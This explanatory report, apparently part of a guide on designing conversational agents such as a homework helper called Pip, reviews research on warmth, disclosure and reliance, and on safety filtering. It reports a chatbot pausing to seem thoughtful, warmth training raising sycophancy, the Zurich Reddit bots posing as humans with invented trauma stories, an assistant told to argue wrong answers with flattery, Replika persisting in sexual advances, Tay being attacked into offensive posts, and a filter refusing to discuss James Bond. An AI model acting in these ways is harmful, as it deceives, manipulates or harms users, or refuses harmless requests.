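### Pauses as a sign of listening

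Counsellors often stay silent for a moment after someone says something painful. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make a chatbot do the same. They studied ten videos of active listening, identified 289 moments where timing seemed to serve a purpose, and sorted them into five types. An agent using their scheme answers a factual question immediately, pauses briefly before challenging a rigid belief, and waits longer when someone is very upset.

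The researchers then had 50 people discuss a career problem and a relationship problem, half with this agent and half with one that always replied as fast as it could. In the career conversation, people rated the pausing agent higher for listening (5.74 out of 7, against 5.05) and for affective trust, the feeling that the agent cares (5.45 against 4.73). Neither rating differed significantly in the relationship conversation, perhaps because so few people took part. People found the pausing agent more human-like in both conversations, but their cognitive trust, or confidence in the agent's competence, did not differ significantly in either.

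Several questions were directly about whether the agent's "response pace" felt caring or attentive, which may have influenced the answers of people who had noticed the pauses. In interviews, participants took the silence as a sign of serious thought, and one found a correction more convincing because it came slowly. But the agent added the delay on purpose, and it did not improve the advice. A pause that gives an upset person time to continue seems harmless, but using one to make an ordinary answer look carefully considered misleads the user about how much to trust it.

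### Whether a warmer model is less accurate

People often soften bad news to protect a relationship, and language models learn from text that people wrote. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to be warm also teaches it to put agreement ahead of accuracy. Sycophancy here means agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs.

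In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had each of the chatbot's replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. The training set was fairly small, with 1,617 conversations according to the preprint. They trained five models on it, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama, and compared each with its original version on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

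In Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the original models got between 4 and 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 4.9 points on general knowledge. The average increase on plain questions was 7.43 points, below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and to 11 points when it included a false belief. The paper gives the example of coughing to stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm model may answer as if it could work.

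Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the gap. In the most important check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warm style caused the additional errors. Simply instructing a model to be warm also tended to reduce accuracy, but less consistently.

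Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They point out that any further training can damage a model if the new material differs from the tasks it will face. They built a similar set of 15,870 conversations and trained three models on the original replies, without changing their tone. Accuracy still fell, often by as much as it did after training for warmth. One Llama model scored 14 points lower on school mathematics and 9 points lower on common misconceptions.

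The two results are hard to fully reconcile. If conversational training alone made models worse, the cold models should have become worse too, and they mostly didn't. But Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and their unaltered replies came from an early version of ChatGPT, so their models may partly have learned an older system's mistakes. They also accept that tone matters. On some tasks, using warm replies for every subject did more damage than matching the tone to the subject.

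The proposed remedy was a smaller training set of 4,803 examples, with a direct tone for mathematics and logic, a firm one for users' false beliefs, a professional one for medicine and safety, and a warm one only for emotional support. Compared with using warmth throughout, this led to a smaller drop in scores on a test of honesty under pressure in two of the three models, and to a gain in the third. Sycophancy remained, however. On a test where the model had to choose whether to agree with the user, the Llama model resisted in 9.6 percent of cases, up from 3.7 percent. That model also got worse at writing code.

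The effect of persona also varies by model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave agreeable and disagreeable personas to 13 open models. Agreeableness greatly increased sycophancy in some, such as Llama 3.1 8B, but had much less effect in others, and some models were less sycophantic with an explicit persona than with a generic prompt. All these models are smaller or older than today's leading ones, and Ibrahim and colleagues say it is uncertain how large the effect is in commercial products. Developers can therefore test the accuracy of the finished agent with its persona, including some questions from users who are sad and mistaken. Accuracy tests do not measure whether warmth also makes people check answers less often.

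### The ethical case for and against human-likeness

The 22 papers that Ferrario and colleagues reviewed are mostly critical of human-likeness. Some argue that a human manner leads people to credit an agent with expertise it lacks. Others warn that simulated care can encourage people to reveal private information or put off seeking help, and that roles such as friend or therapist imply a loyalty that software can't offer. It also becomes less clear who is responsible when a "companion" gives bad advice.

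The arguments in favour are more tentative. A friendly manner may bring relief to people in distress and make them more open to getting care. It may also help people who find formal interfaces intimidating. Only six of the 22 papers report empirical research, so there is little evidence of how often these harms and benefits occur.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a human-like agent deceives people who know it is a machine. Friend and Goffin compare talking to a chatbot with engaging with fiction, where a reader can cry over a character without believing the character exists. Bakir and McStay accept that an illusion can be harmless if users enter it knowingly, but object when companies exploit it to keep people engaged. Marchegiani thinks deception is the wrong test, because a false belief can undermine someone's autonomy even if nobody intended to mislead them.

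Marchegiani's point seems right for safety purposes, since a user who takes medical advice from a supposed expert suffers the same harm whatever the designer intended. Ferrario and colleagues conclude that simple cues that make an agent easier to use may be acceptable, but simulated expertise, empathy or friendship needs much stronger justification. By that standard, a homework helper can have a name and a cheerful tone, but it shouldn't claim to have gone to school. Some of the papers also treat telling users they are talking to an AI as a minimum requirement.

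### What disclosure does to trust and sales

Operators have a commercial reason not to tell users they are talking to a machine. Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company who received a sales call about a loan. A voice chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as skilled staff and about four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. Customers hung up sooner and judged the same bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

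This was a field experiment with real purchases, so it is much stronger evidence than a questionnaire. But a lost sale does not necessarily harm the customer, who may have had good reasons not to discuss a loan with a machine. The technology is also old, and people who now use chatbots every week may react less strongly.

Disclosure can also reduce cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated game in which both sides do better by cooperating. Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than human players did. This advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing a bot, and experience of the bot's cooperative play didn't restore it.

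Labelling a partner as an AI only partly affects emotional closeness. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 university students spend 15 minutes exchanging answers to a series of questions with a partner. The partner's answers had been prepared in advance, some by real students and others by Google's PaLM 2, which had invented six student characters. Among participants who believed their partner was human, the AI's answers to personal questions created more closeness than the real students' answers, apparently because they revealed more about the supposed writer.

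Other participants were told they were talking to an AI, though for half of them this was false. The label varied independently of the answers, so the researchers could measure its effect separately. People who were told they were talking to an AI wrote less and felt less close, but they still felt some closeness. The AI's personal disclosures were also made up, since PaLM 2 had never been a student. If an operator labels an agent as AI but lets it reminisce about its childhood, users get conflicting messages.

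### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments and posted them on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts they used, which were socialbots in the social-media sense, not only lacked an AI label but appeared to belong to ordinary people.

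Some comments included invented life stories and were written as if by a male survivor of rape, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the argument could appeal to that person.

The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them afterward, and they told members in April 2025. According to a draft summary of the results, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have ruined the test and said they had checked every comment for harm. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's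 rules, but the advice was not binding. The university later issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The main result is weaker than it looks. The human average includes careless one-line replies, and no group of users saw the same comments with an AI label, so nobody can tell how much of the persuasion depended on concealment. The argument about consent is also unconvincing because, as the moderators pointed out, OpenAI had already tested persuasion with posts from the same forum without experimenting on its members.

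The people who replied had no chance to decide how to treat a machine's argument, or whether to share their own experiences with a machine. A label would have solved only part of this, because "I was assaulted" is still a false statement when it is labeled as AI-written.

### Disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design conversational agents so that people know they are dealing with an AI system. The information must be clear and arrive no later than the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It does not apply where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Operators should be careful with that exception, because a caller may not recognize an AI system that would be obvious in a window headed "AI assistant".

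Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Newer state laws focus on companion chatbots and apply whether or not anyone intends to mislead. The 12 laws that Tobey and colleagues compared differ on when operators must disclose that the chatbot is a machine. Some require a notice at the start, while others require repeated or permanent notices, often with stricter rules for minors. Washington's law will also require operators to prevent a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human. Several states forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado's law extends this to other professions, including dietitians and attorneys.

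New York requires companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243 requires a notice whenever a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human.

### Whether reminders help

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University doubt that people become attached to chatbots because they forget what they are talking to, which would justify repeated reminders. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument, which appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. Campos-Castillo told The Independent that some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. They expect that, unlike a classmate, it won't judge them or tell the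 whole school, so a reminder that it's a machine only repeats something they already know and like.

The same reminder may hurt someone who is lonely, since it points out that the only one listening is not a person. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that the risk is lower in less emotional conversations. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. One case can't show that reminders cause such thoughts, and the paper is an opinion piece with no new experiment.

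Still, supporters of the three-hour rule have no good evidence that it reduces attachment either. The argument is also much weaker against an opening notice, which comes before people have confided anything. A reasonable compromise is to disclose clearly at the start, keep a small label on screen, answer honestly whenever someone asks, and avoid interrupting a painful conversation with a stock reminder unless the law requires one.

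### Wording one disclosure

Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to identify the best phrasing for reminders, so for now designers have to rely on judgement. The table compares five opening messages that a 13-year-old might see from the homework helper, here called Pip.

| Wording | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "I'm Pip, an AI homework helper. I'm a computer program, not a person, and I sometimes make mistakes. To ask for a human tutor, type TUTOR." | Good. It uses plain words, comes before any conversation and offers an alternative. |
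| "Hi, I'm Maya! I've been looking forward to meeting you." | Bad. It has a human name, claims a feeling and discloses nothing. |
| "Meet Maya, your virtual study buddy." | Bad. A human tutor who works online could also be "virtual", and "buddy" claims a friendship. |
| "Responses may be generated in whole or in part by automated technologies." | Bad. "May" leaves open whether a person is typing, and few 13-year-olds would read to the end. |
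| "Warning: you are talking to a machine that cannot care about you." | Bad. It is clear, but needlessly harsh to a pupil who came for company, and it offers no other help. |

The good version is longer than the others. The designers should keep its first two sentences on screen and, if necessary, shorten the rest rather than move half of the text behind a link. When a human tutor takes over, the name and label have to change immediately, or pupils won't know which replies came from a person.

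Pip's one-hour sessions are too short to trigger a three-hour reminder, but a pupil may still write that nobody at school talks to them. Pip could reply, "That sounds hard. I'm an AI, so I can't be there at school with you. Is there an adult you'd feel all right telling?" This repeats the disclosure as a reason to involve a person. During the trial, the company can ask pupils after their sessions who or what they were talking to, and rewrite the opening message if any say it was a tutor.

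## Helping users rely on the agent only when it is right

Knowing that Pip is a program doesn't help pupils tell which of its answers are wrong. Neither does the warning in its opening message that it sometimes makes mistakes, because that applies equally to every answer. Pupils need a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and designers need a way to check whether pupils act on it.

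### Measuring both kinds of error

Researchers usually measure reliance by giving people a mixture of right and wrong answers from an agent and recording which ones they accept. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that they reject. Neither rate is informative alone, since someone who rejects every answer never over-relies. Researchers therefore also count how many questions people get right in the end.

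Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and is right on 80. Users accept 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. They work out the other 10 questions themselves and get half right, so they end with 76 + 5 = 81 correct. After the operator adds a warning, users accept 68 right answers and 6 wrong ones. They work out the other 26 questions themselves and again get half right, so they end with 68 + 13 = 81 correct.

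| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Under-reliance | 4 of 80 (5%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Questions users work out themselves | 10 | 26 |
| Final correct answers | 81 | 81 |

The warning made users reject eight more of the agent's wrong answers but also eight more of its right ones, so the gains and losses cancelled out. An operator that tracked only over-reliance would miss the losses and call the warning a success. If users get a share *p* of their own answers right, they end with 76 + 10*p* right answers before the warning and 68 + 26*p* after it, so the warning helps only when *p* is above one half. Users who are right 70 percent of the time go from 83 to about 86, while those who are right 30 percent of the time fall from 79 to about 76. The same warning can therefore help a physics teacher and harm a beginner.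 It helps even less if users do worst on the questions the agent also gets wrong.

A better way to check answers can help users more than a stronger warning. If users looked up the 26 questions in a source that was right 90 percent of the time, they would end with about 91 correct answers overall. Even when a warning leaves the total number of correct answers unchanged, the extra work it creates for users may be worthwhile if the agent's errors are more dangerous than their own.

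It is hard to decide what counts as acceptance, because people who give the same answer as the agent may have already believed it. Researchers can address this by recording people's own answers before showing them the agent's.

### Experience with an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether people stop following bad advice as they experience more of it. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, logic, probability and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

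The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded who switched to its answer. The 123 students in the first experiment were told the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 students in the second were not.

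| Share persuaded in the fifth conversation | Assistant right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong on four questions in a row was as persuasive on the fifth as one that had been right on all four. With feedback, people adjusted, but most still followed the assistant that had always been wrong. They had been particularly unsure about the fifth question, which made them easier to persuade.

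All these students had read that the advisor "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically, but they still relied heavily on bad advice. Many chatbots display a similar warning under the text box.

The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. The researchers assigned feedback at random, and for the fifth question they chose one that the participant had already answered correctly, with 95 percent confidence on average. The assistant then argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, it persuaded 67 percent of participants if it had always been right before and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, which was not a significant difference.

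Feedback therefore protected people from a bad assistant but made them more likely to accept a rare error from a good one. Two thirds of those who had seen a perfect record gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Users cannot tell from a good average whether the next answer is right, which is why Lee and See wanted trust to vary with the function and the moment.

In the fourth experiment, American adults talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant playing the advisor, and all of them received feedback. They ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83 percent of conversations and with the human advisors in 65 percent. The gap was already there in the first conversation, where GPT-5 persuaded 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it and human advisors persuaded 50 percent. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisors and lose it only when they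 see errors.

These results show that people relied heavily on the assistant from the start, but prior trust may not fully explain why. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors' and used much more mathematics. In the third experiment, a one-line message stating the assistant's answer persuaded only 17 percent of people on the final question, compared with 42 percent for a conversation, which suggests that the arguments accounted for much of the persuasion.

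In the second experiment, people whose assistant was always wrong rated it as incorrect more often than people whose assistant was always right, but they followed it just as much. People were also harder to convince of a falsehood when they were already sure of the truth. Across the experiments, people who were 90 percent confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true claim than a false one. At 50 percent confidence this difference almost vanished, which matters because people mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of.

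The experiments have several limits. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, had only five short conversations, and used an assistant instructed to argue for whatever answer it was given. Few real agents are wrong every time, but real users also rarely get the correct answer a minute after taking advice. Someone who asks about a career change may never learn whether the advice was good.

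### Who checks, and what warmth changes

Users who get no feedback on whether an agent's answer is right can still check it elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and a web-search button. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1, got three right and three wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten with emoji, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!"

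Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened, which is more precise than asking them afterwards whether they checked. The researchers then compared how often participants agreed with the chatbot, how often they were right and which pages they opened, separately for the chatbot's right and wrong answers.

Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers was largely a matter of habit. For every question, 82 participants opened an ordinary website, while 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open one. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answers.

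Warmth made no detectable difference to checking either, but it roughly doubled the odds that someone agreed with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth sways users without their noticing when sources conflict. However, its estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large and only just missed statistical significance. Warmth also had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, so it may simply make people more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot tells them.

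The trade-off from the worked example also appears in the results. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of both its wrong and its right answers, and were slightly less accurate overall. By contrast, participants more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly less accurate when it was right.

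People who consulted other AI tools, such as a second chatbot or an AI search summary, got more questions right, while visiting ordinary websites made no difference. Yazan and colleagues therefore recommend checking with another AI tool, but the evidence for this is weak. People who generally used such tools did better, but they did no better on the questions where they used them more than usual, so the difference may come from the people rather than the tools. The researchers also chose questions on which websites contradict one another, which put web search at a disadvantage.

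### Uncertainty wording and confidence labels

An agent could help by expressing doubt when its answer is likely to be wrong. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on how to word this doubt, in which people answered medical questions with an AI search tool. The phrase "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the tool less often and answer more accurately. "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Yazan and colleagues point out that people who saw the AI's answers still did worse overall than people who worked without them.

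Although the details of wording may have changed as people got used to chatbots, an expression of doubt still improves decisions only if it appears mostly on wrong answers. If an agent hedges every answer, users get a general warning but can't tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

Interface designers have tried to show doubt with factuality indicators, which are labels or other features that help users judge whether an answer is true. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) first interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. All thought it would help to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some read it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer matched its source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot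 had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each, in which a chatbot answered a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with no indicator or with one of five: a label reading high or low confidence, the same information in a chat bubble, a percentage (85 or 30), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

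Participants rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. The average rating was 3.77 for answers shown with a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 for those with a low-confidence one. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63. The indicator therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and neither had much effect, even though the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high.

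Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. As in Jones and colleagues' experiments, the outcome mattered far more than any signal shown beforehand.

Participants rated a screenshot and never had to choose an answer, so the study did not directly test reliance. The researchers also assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the indicators could not have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Still, a well-calibrated indicator would have to influence people much more than these did to prevent many mistakes.

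Warren and colleagues favour cautious indicators, partly because trust fell further when a chatbot had displayed high confidence. That makes sense for drug doses, but when an agent is usually right, constant caution would lead users to reject correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a reply reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

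### Sources and prompts to check

Unlike a percentage, a source lets users examine the claim itself. Research that Warren and colleagues review suggests that people who open sources get better at telling when to rely on an answer, though some over-reliance remains. In the same research, sources also appeared to make answers more credible to users. Chatbots sometimes invent sources or misdescribe real ones. The interviewees wanted to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim, because following links takes time they often don't have.

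How often people say they check AI answers depends heavily on how researchers ask. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American users, about 95 percent said they verified answers at least some of the time. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. These results are compatible because someone who checks one answer in twenty fits both descriptions.

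In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) collected 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's reply and the user's next message from real conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute to research. About 369,000 of the replies contained a claim or recommendation that the user then engaged with. In 28.7 percent of these cases, users asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

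The study also found that chatbots refer to evidence far more often than they provide it. Appeals to research, experts or other authorities appeared in 31.9 percent of the replies and web addresses in only 1.33 percent, a ratio of about 24 to 1. The software that detected these appeals made mistakes, so the true ratio is probably between 10 and 20 to 1. Some links that users could see may also be missing from the saved records. An operator can avoid the problem in its own tests by counting only sources that a user can open.

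A chatbot's wording seemed to have little influence on whether users checked its answers. The odds that users asked for support rather than accepting the answer were 10 percent higher after a reply that expressed uncertainty and 23 percent higher after one that suggested checking. These associations may not be causal, because harder questions may lead to both more caveats and more doubt. Users' behaviour varied much more between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 70 percent of the answers, which fits the evidence that checking is a habit.

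A language model sorted the users' messages, and one human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its labels for checking and disputing. The records don't include which links people opened or whether the answers were right. The 71.3 percent acceptance rate therefore doesn't measure over-reliance, and many of the accepted answers were probably correct. Some of the checking was also weak, because users who typed "Are you sure?" were asking the system to judge its own answer.

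A stronger prompt makes people think before they can accept an answer, for instance by having them enter their own first. Biswas and Lin cite research suggesting that such methods can reduce over-reliance but require extra effort. That effort is reasonable when checking a drug dose, but users would soon resent it when asking for a synonym.

### Choosing between the methods for a homework helper

Each method could take a different form in Pip, and some suit homework better than others.

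| Method | How Pip could use it | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed uncertainty | Name the step it is unsure of, if tests show that such steps are often wrong | Directs attention to a likely error | Pupils also reject right steps |
| Sources | Show the relevant lines from the textbook beside the explanation | Pupils can check without leaving the page | The lines lend credibility to an explanation they don't support |
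| Factuality indicator | Mark answers that a separate calculator has confirmed | Has one clear meaning | Pupils assume the whole explanation is confirmed |
| Feedback on past errors | Let pupils enter the textbook's answer and see where Pip went wrong | Has the best evidence of changing reliance | A run of right answers makes the next error more convincing |
| Prompt to check | Ask for the pupil's own answer first, then show how to test the result | Works even when Pip gives no sign of doubt | Pupils type anything to get past it |

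For algebra, the company could reasonably start with the prompt and the feedback. A pupil who puts *x* = 4 back into the equation can tell within seconds, without relying on Pip, whether it works. An essay on the causes of a war can't be checked this way, so sources matter more there. A confidence percentage is the least attractive option because people interpret it so differently.

To compare versions, the company can run a trial in which some of Pip's explanations contain known errors, and correct those errors before each pupil leaves. It should record over-reliance, under-reliance and final scores for each version, separately for stronger and weaker pupils. If a version makes pupils accept fewer answers, right and wrong alike, its effect on scores will depend on how well they do without Pip.

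### Whether openness costs trust, and the chatbot as salesperson

Gulati and Oliver argue that people trust chatbots because they infer competence from fluent language, apparent empathy, quick and consistent replies, and convenience. A chatbot can have all of these and still give wrong answers. Factory operators, by contrast, learn a machine's limits through training and repeated observation. Gulati and Oliver expect that following the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI could reduce trust, because doing so means being open about how systems work and where they fail.

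A few of Ryser and colleagues' participants seem to have lost trust during the survey, after seeing an example of a hallucination. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." But reliance stayed very high after the general warning in Jones and colleagues' experiments, and the low-confidence indicators in Warren and colleagues' experiment made little difference to ratings. Vague disclosure of possible errors seems to reduce users' trust only slightly, but it also gives them little protection.

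Openness about particular answers has a larger effect, and whether it makes an agent more or less persuasive depends on the agent's record. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback made the assistant that had always been wrong less persuasive and the one that had always been right more persuasive. Gulati and Oliver's prediction therefore holds only for an agent with a bad record. However, the extra trust in the assistant with a good record led people to a wrong answer in this experiment.

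Gulati and Oliver compare chatbots to salespeople, citing OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT as a reason to expect conflicts of interest. Jones and colleagues' results make the comparison more worrying, because their assistant had instructions to mislead and participants could not tell. On seven-point scales, people whose assistant had always been wrong rated honest error 5.7 and deliberate instruction 5.9 as explanations. The assistant's odds of persuading people were about two and a half times as high when its first message flattered them, although the researchers did not assign flattery at random.

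An agent with a sales target might therefore succeed without users noticing the target. The researchers gave this assistant its goal, so the result does not show that ordinary chatbots work against their users. The third experiment also suggests that reliance is less social than the comparison implies. A good track record increased the influence of one-line hints as well as conversations, so people may have treated the assistant partly as an instrument with a known accuracy.

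The comparison helps users most when the operator gains from a particular answer, such as a recommendation to buy its own product. A shopper can then reasonably ask who profits from the recommendation and look for a source that doesn't. For a physics problem, the comparison mostly makes users more suspicious in general, which in Yazan and colleagues' experiment was associated with rejecting right answers as well as wrong ones. A pupil with an algebra problem would do better to test the result.

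## Keeping harmful content out of conversations

A pupil can check Pip's algebra, but some replies, such as a sexual remark to a 13-year-old, do harm whether or not anyone believes them. Dinan and colleagues describe three kinds of unsafe reply: the agent introduces harmful content itself, agrees with a user's harmful statement, or falsely presents itself as an expert.

These three kinds of harm need different checks. When an agent introduces harmful content itself, the harm can often be detected from the reply alone. "I agree with you!" is harmful only when it answers something like a racist claim, so a check for harmful agreement has to include the user's message. Bad expert advice may contain no offensive words, so detecting it requires recognising the user's situation and knowing what good advice would be.

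### Tay and Replika

Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, after its chatbot XiaoIce had attracted about 40 million users in China. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the company added filters, ran user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the bot before putting it on Twitter. Within 24 hours, a group of users launched a coordinated attack on a weakness Microsoft had overlooked. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay first parroted other people's remarks, then produced racially and politically charged posts of its own.

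Microsoft apologised without explaining how the attack worked, so the case offers little evidence about the technical cause. It does show that a bot can pass tests with willing participants and still fail when hostile strangers try to break it.

An agent can also cause harm unprovoked. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analysed reviews in which Replika users described unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. In 177 reviews, 22.1 percent of the sample, users complained that the behaviour persisted, in some cases after they had told the chatbot "no" or "stop". Many accused the developers of using intimate conversations to make money. Reviews can't show how common the problem was, but an operator that tested only for attacks by users would have missed it.

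Removing offensive text from the training data only partly solves the problem. Dinan and colleagues cite research in which models trained on cleaned data still produced toxic replies to certain prompts, and flirted or retaliated when users abused them.

### The Alexa Prize

The Alexa Prize was the longest public trial of socialbots. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) describes its first year, when sixteen university teams entered a $2.5 million competition. Anyone in the United States with an Alexa device could say "Alexa, let's chat". They heard a short introduction and then talked to a randomly chosen socialbot, which didn't identify the team that built it. Afterwards Alexa asked for a rating from one to five.

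The goal was a coherent, engaging conversation that lasted 20 minutes and earned a rating of at least 4, according to Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018) in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*. The early bots fell well short. Fang (2019), in *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot*, reports that the first winner averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds and a score of 3.17 with a panel of judges. Among ordinary users in 2018, the median conversation lasted 2 minutes 18 seconds.

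A user can enjoy an unsafe conversation, so Amazon needed safeguards that didn't depend on user ratings. In the first year it gave the teams a list of offensive words and encouraged them to clean their data. If a user brought up sex, the bots suggested other topics. Amazon also monitored the bots' replies and switched off any bot that was profane or offensive. Its team then had to fix the problem and wait at least six hours before the bot could return. Ram and colleagues say such incidents remained rare, but the monitoring relied on a word list, so it could have missed offensive replies made of ordinary words.

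For the second year, Amazon trained a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories such as safe and unsafe. The developers first ranked internet forums by how often their users wrote any of about 800 offensive words. A simpler classifier then picked out comments that were very likely to be offensive or very likely to be harmless. The final classifier learned from 10 million comments of each type, which would have taken years to label by hand.

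Khatri and colleagues compared the word list and the classifier on 6,000 remarks from Alexa Prize conversations. The list had an F1 score of 63.0 out of 100 and the classifier 95.5. F1 combines the share of flagged remarks that are offensive with the share of offensive remarks that the filter flags. The list missed "They are fat and ugly" and "why don't you get a life you sicko", while the classifier caught both. Adding "ugly" to the list would have caught the first remark, but it would also have blocked a conversation about the ugly duckling.

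The classifier also flagged a remark calling Santa Claus a lie and another naming Jerusalem as Israel's capital. Khatri and colleagues present both as difficult cases that it detected correctly. They don't explain why, but the first might upset children and the second takes a side in a political dispute. A history tutor that could not discuss Jerusalem would be much less useful. An operator that uses someone else's classifier therefore also adopts their view of what is sensitive.

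The classifier took word combinations into account, but it was trained on separate comments, so it probably learned little about replies that are offensive only because of what came before. Some teams tried to use more context. The Eve team, for example, sorted words into those that were blatantly offensive, often appeared near offensive language, or might upset a particular user. Its bot discussed words in the last group only with the user's permission.

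Designers must also decide what the system does after a filter flags something. Dinan and colleagues describe a comparison by Xu and colleagues, who tried cleaning the training data, teaching the model better responses, and blocking particular words as it wrote. They had the most success running a classifier on both the user's message and the draft reply, and sending a canned reply if it flagged either as offensive. Canned replies are dull, but the operator can read them all in advance.

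### Why a socialbot refused to discuss James Bond

By the fourth competition, the rules required bots to filter anything potentially sensitive about alcohol, disability, emergencies, finance, law, medicine, politics, psychology, religion, sex, society or violence. Basu, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe in *CASPR* how their team at the University of Texas at Dallas compiled a long list of phrases on these subjects. The bot refused to continue when users mentioned James Bond, because a bond is also a financial product, and the users became frustrated.

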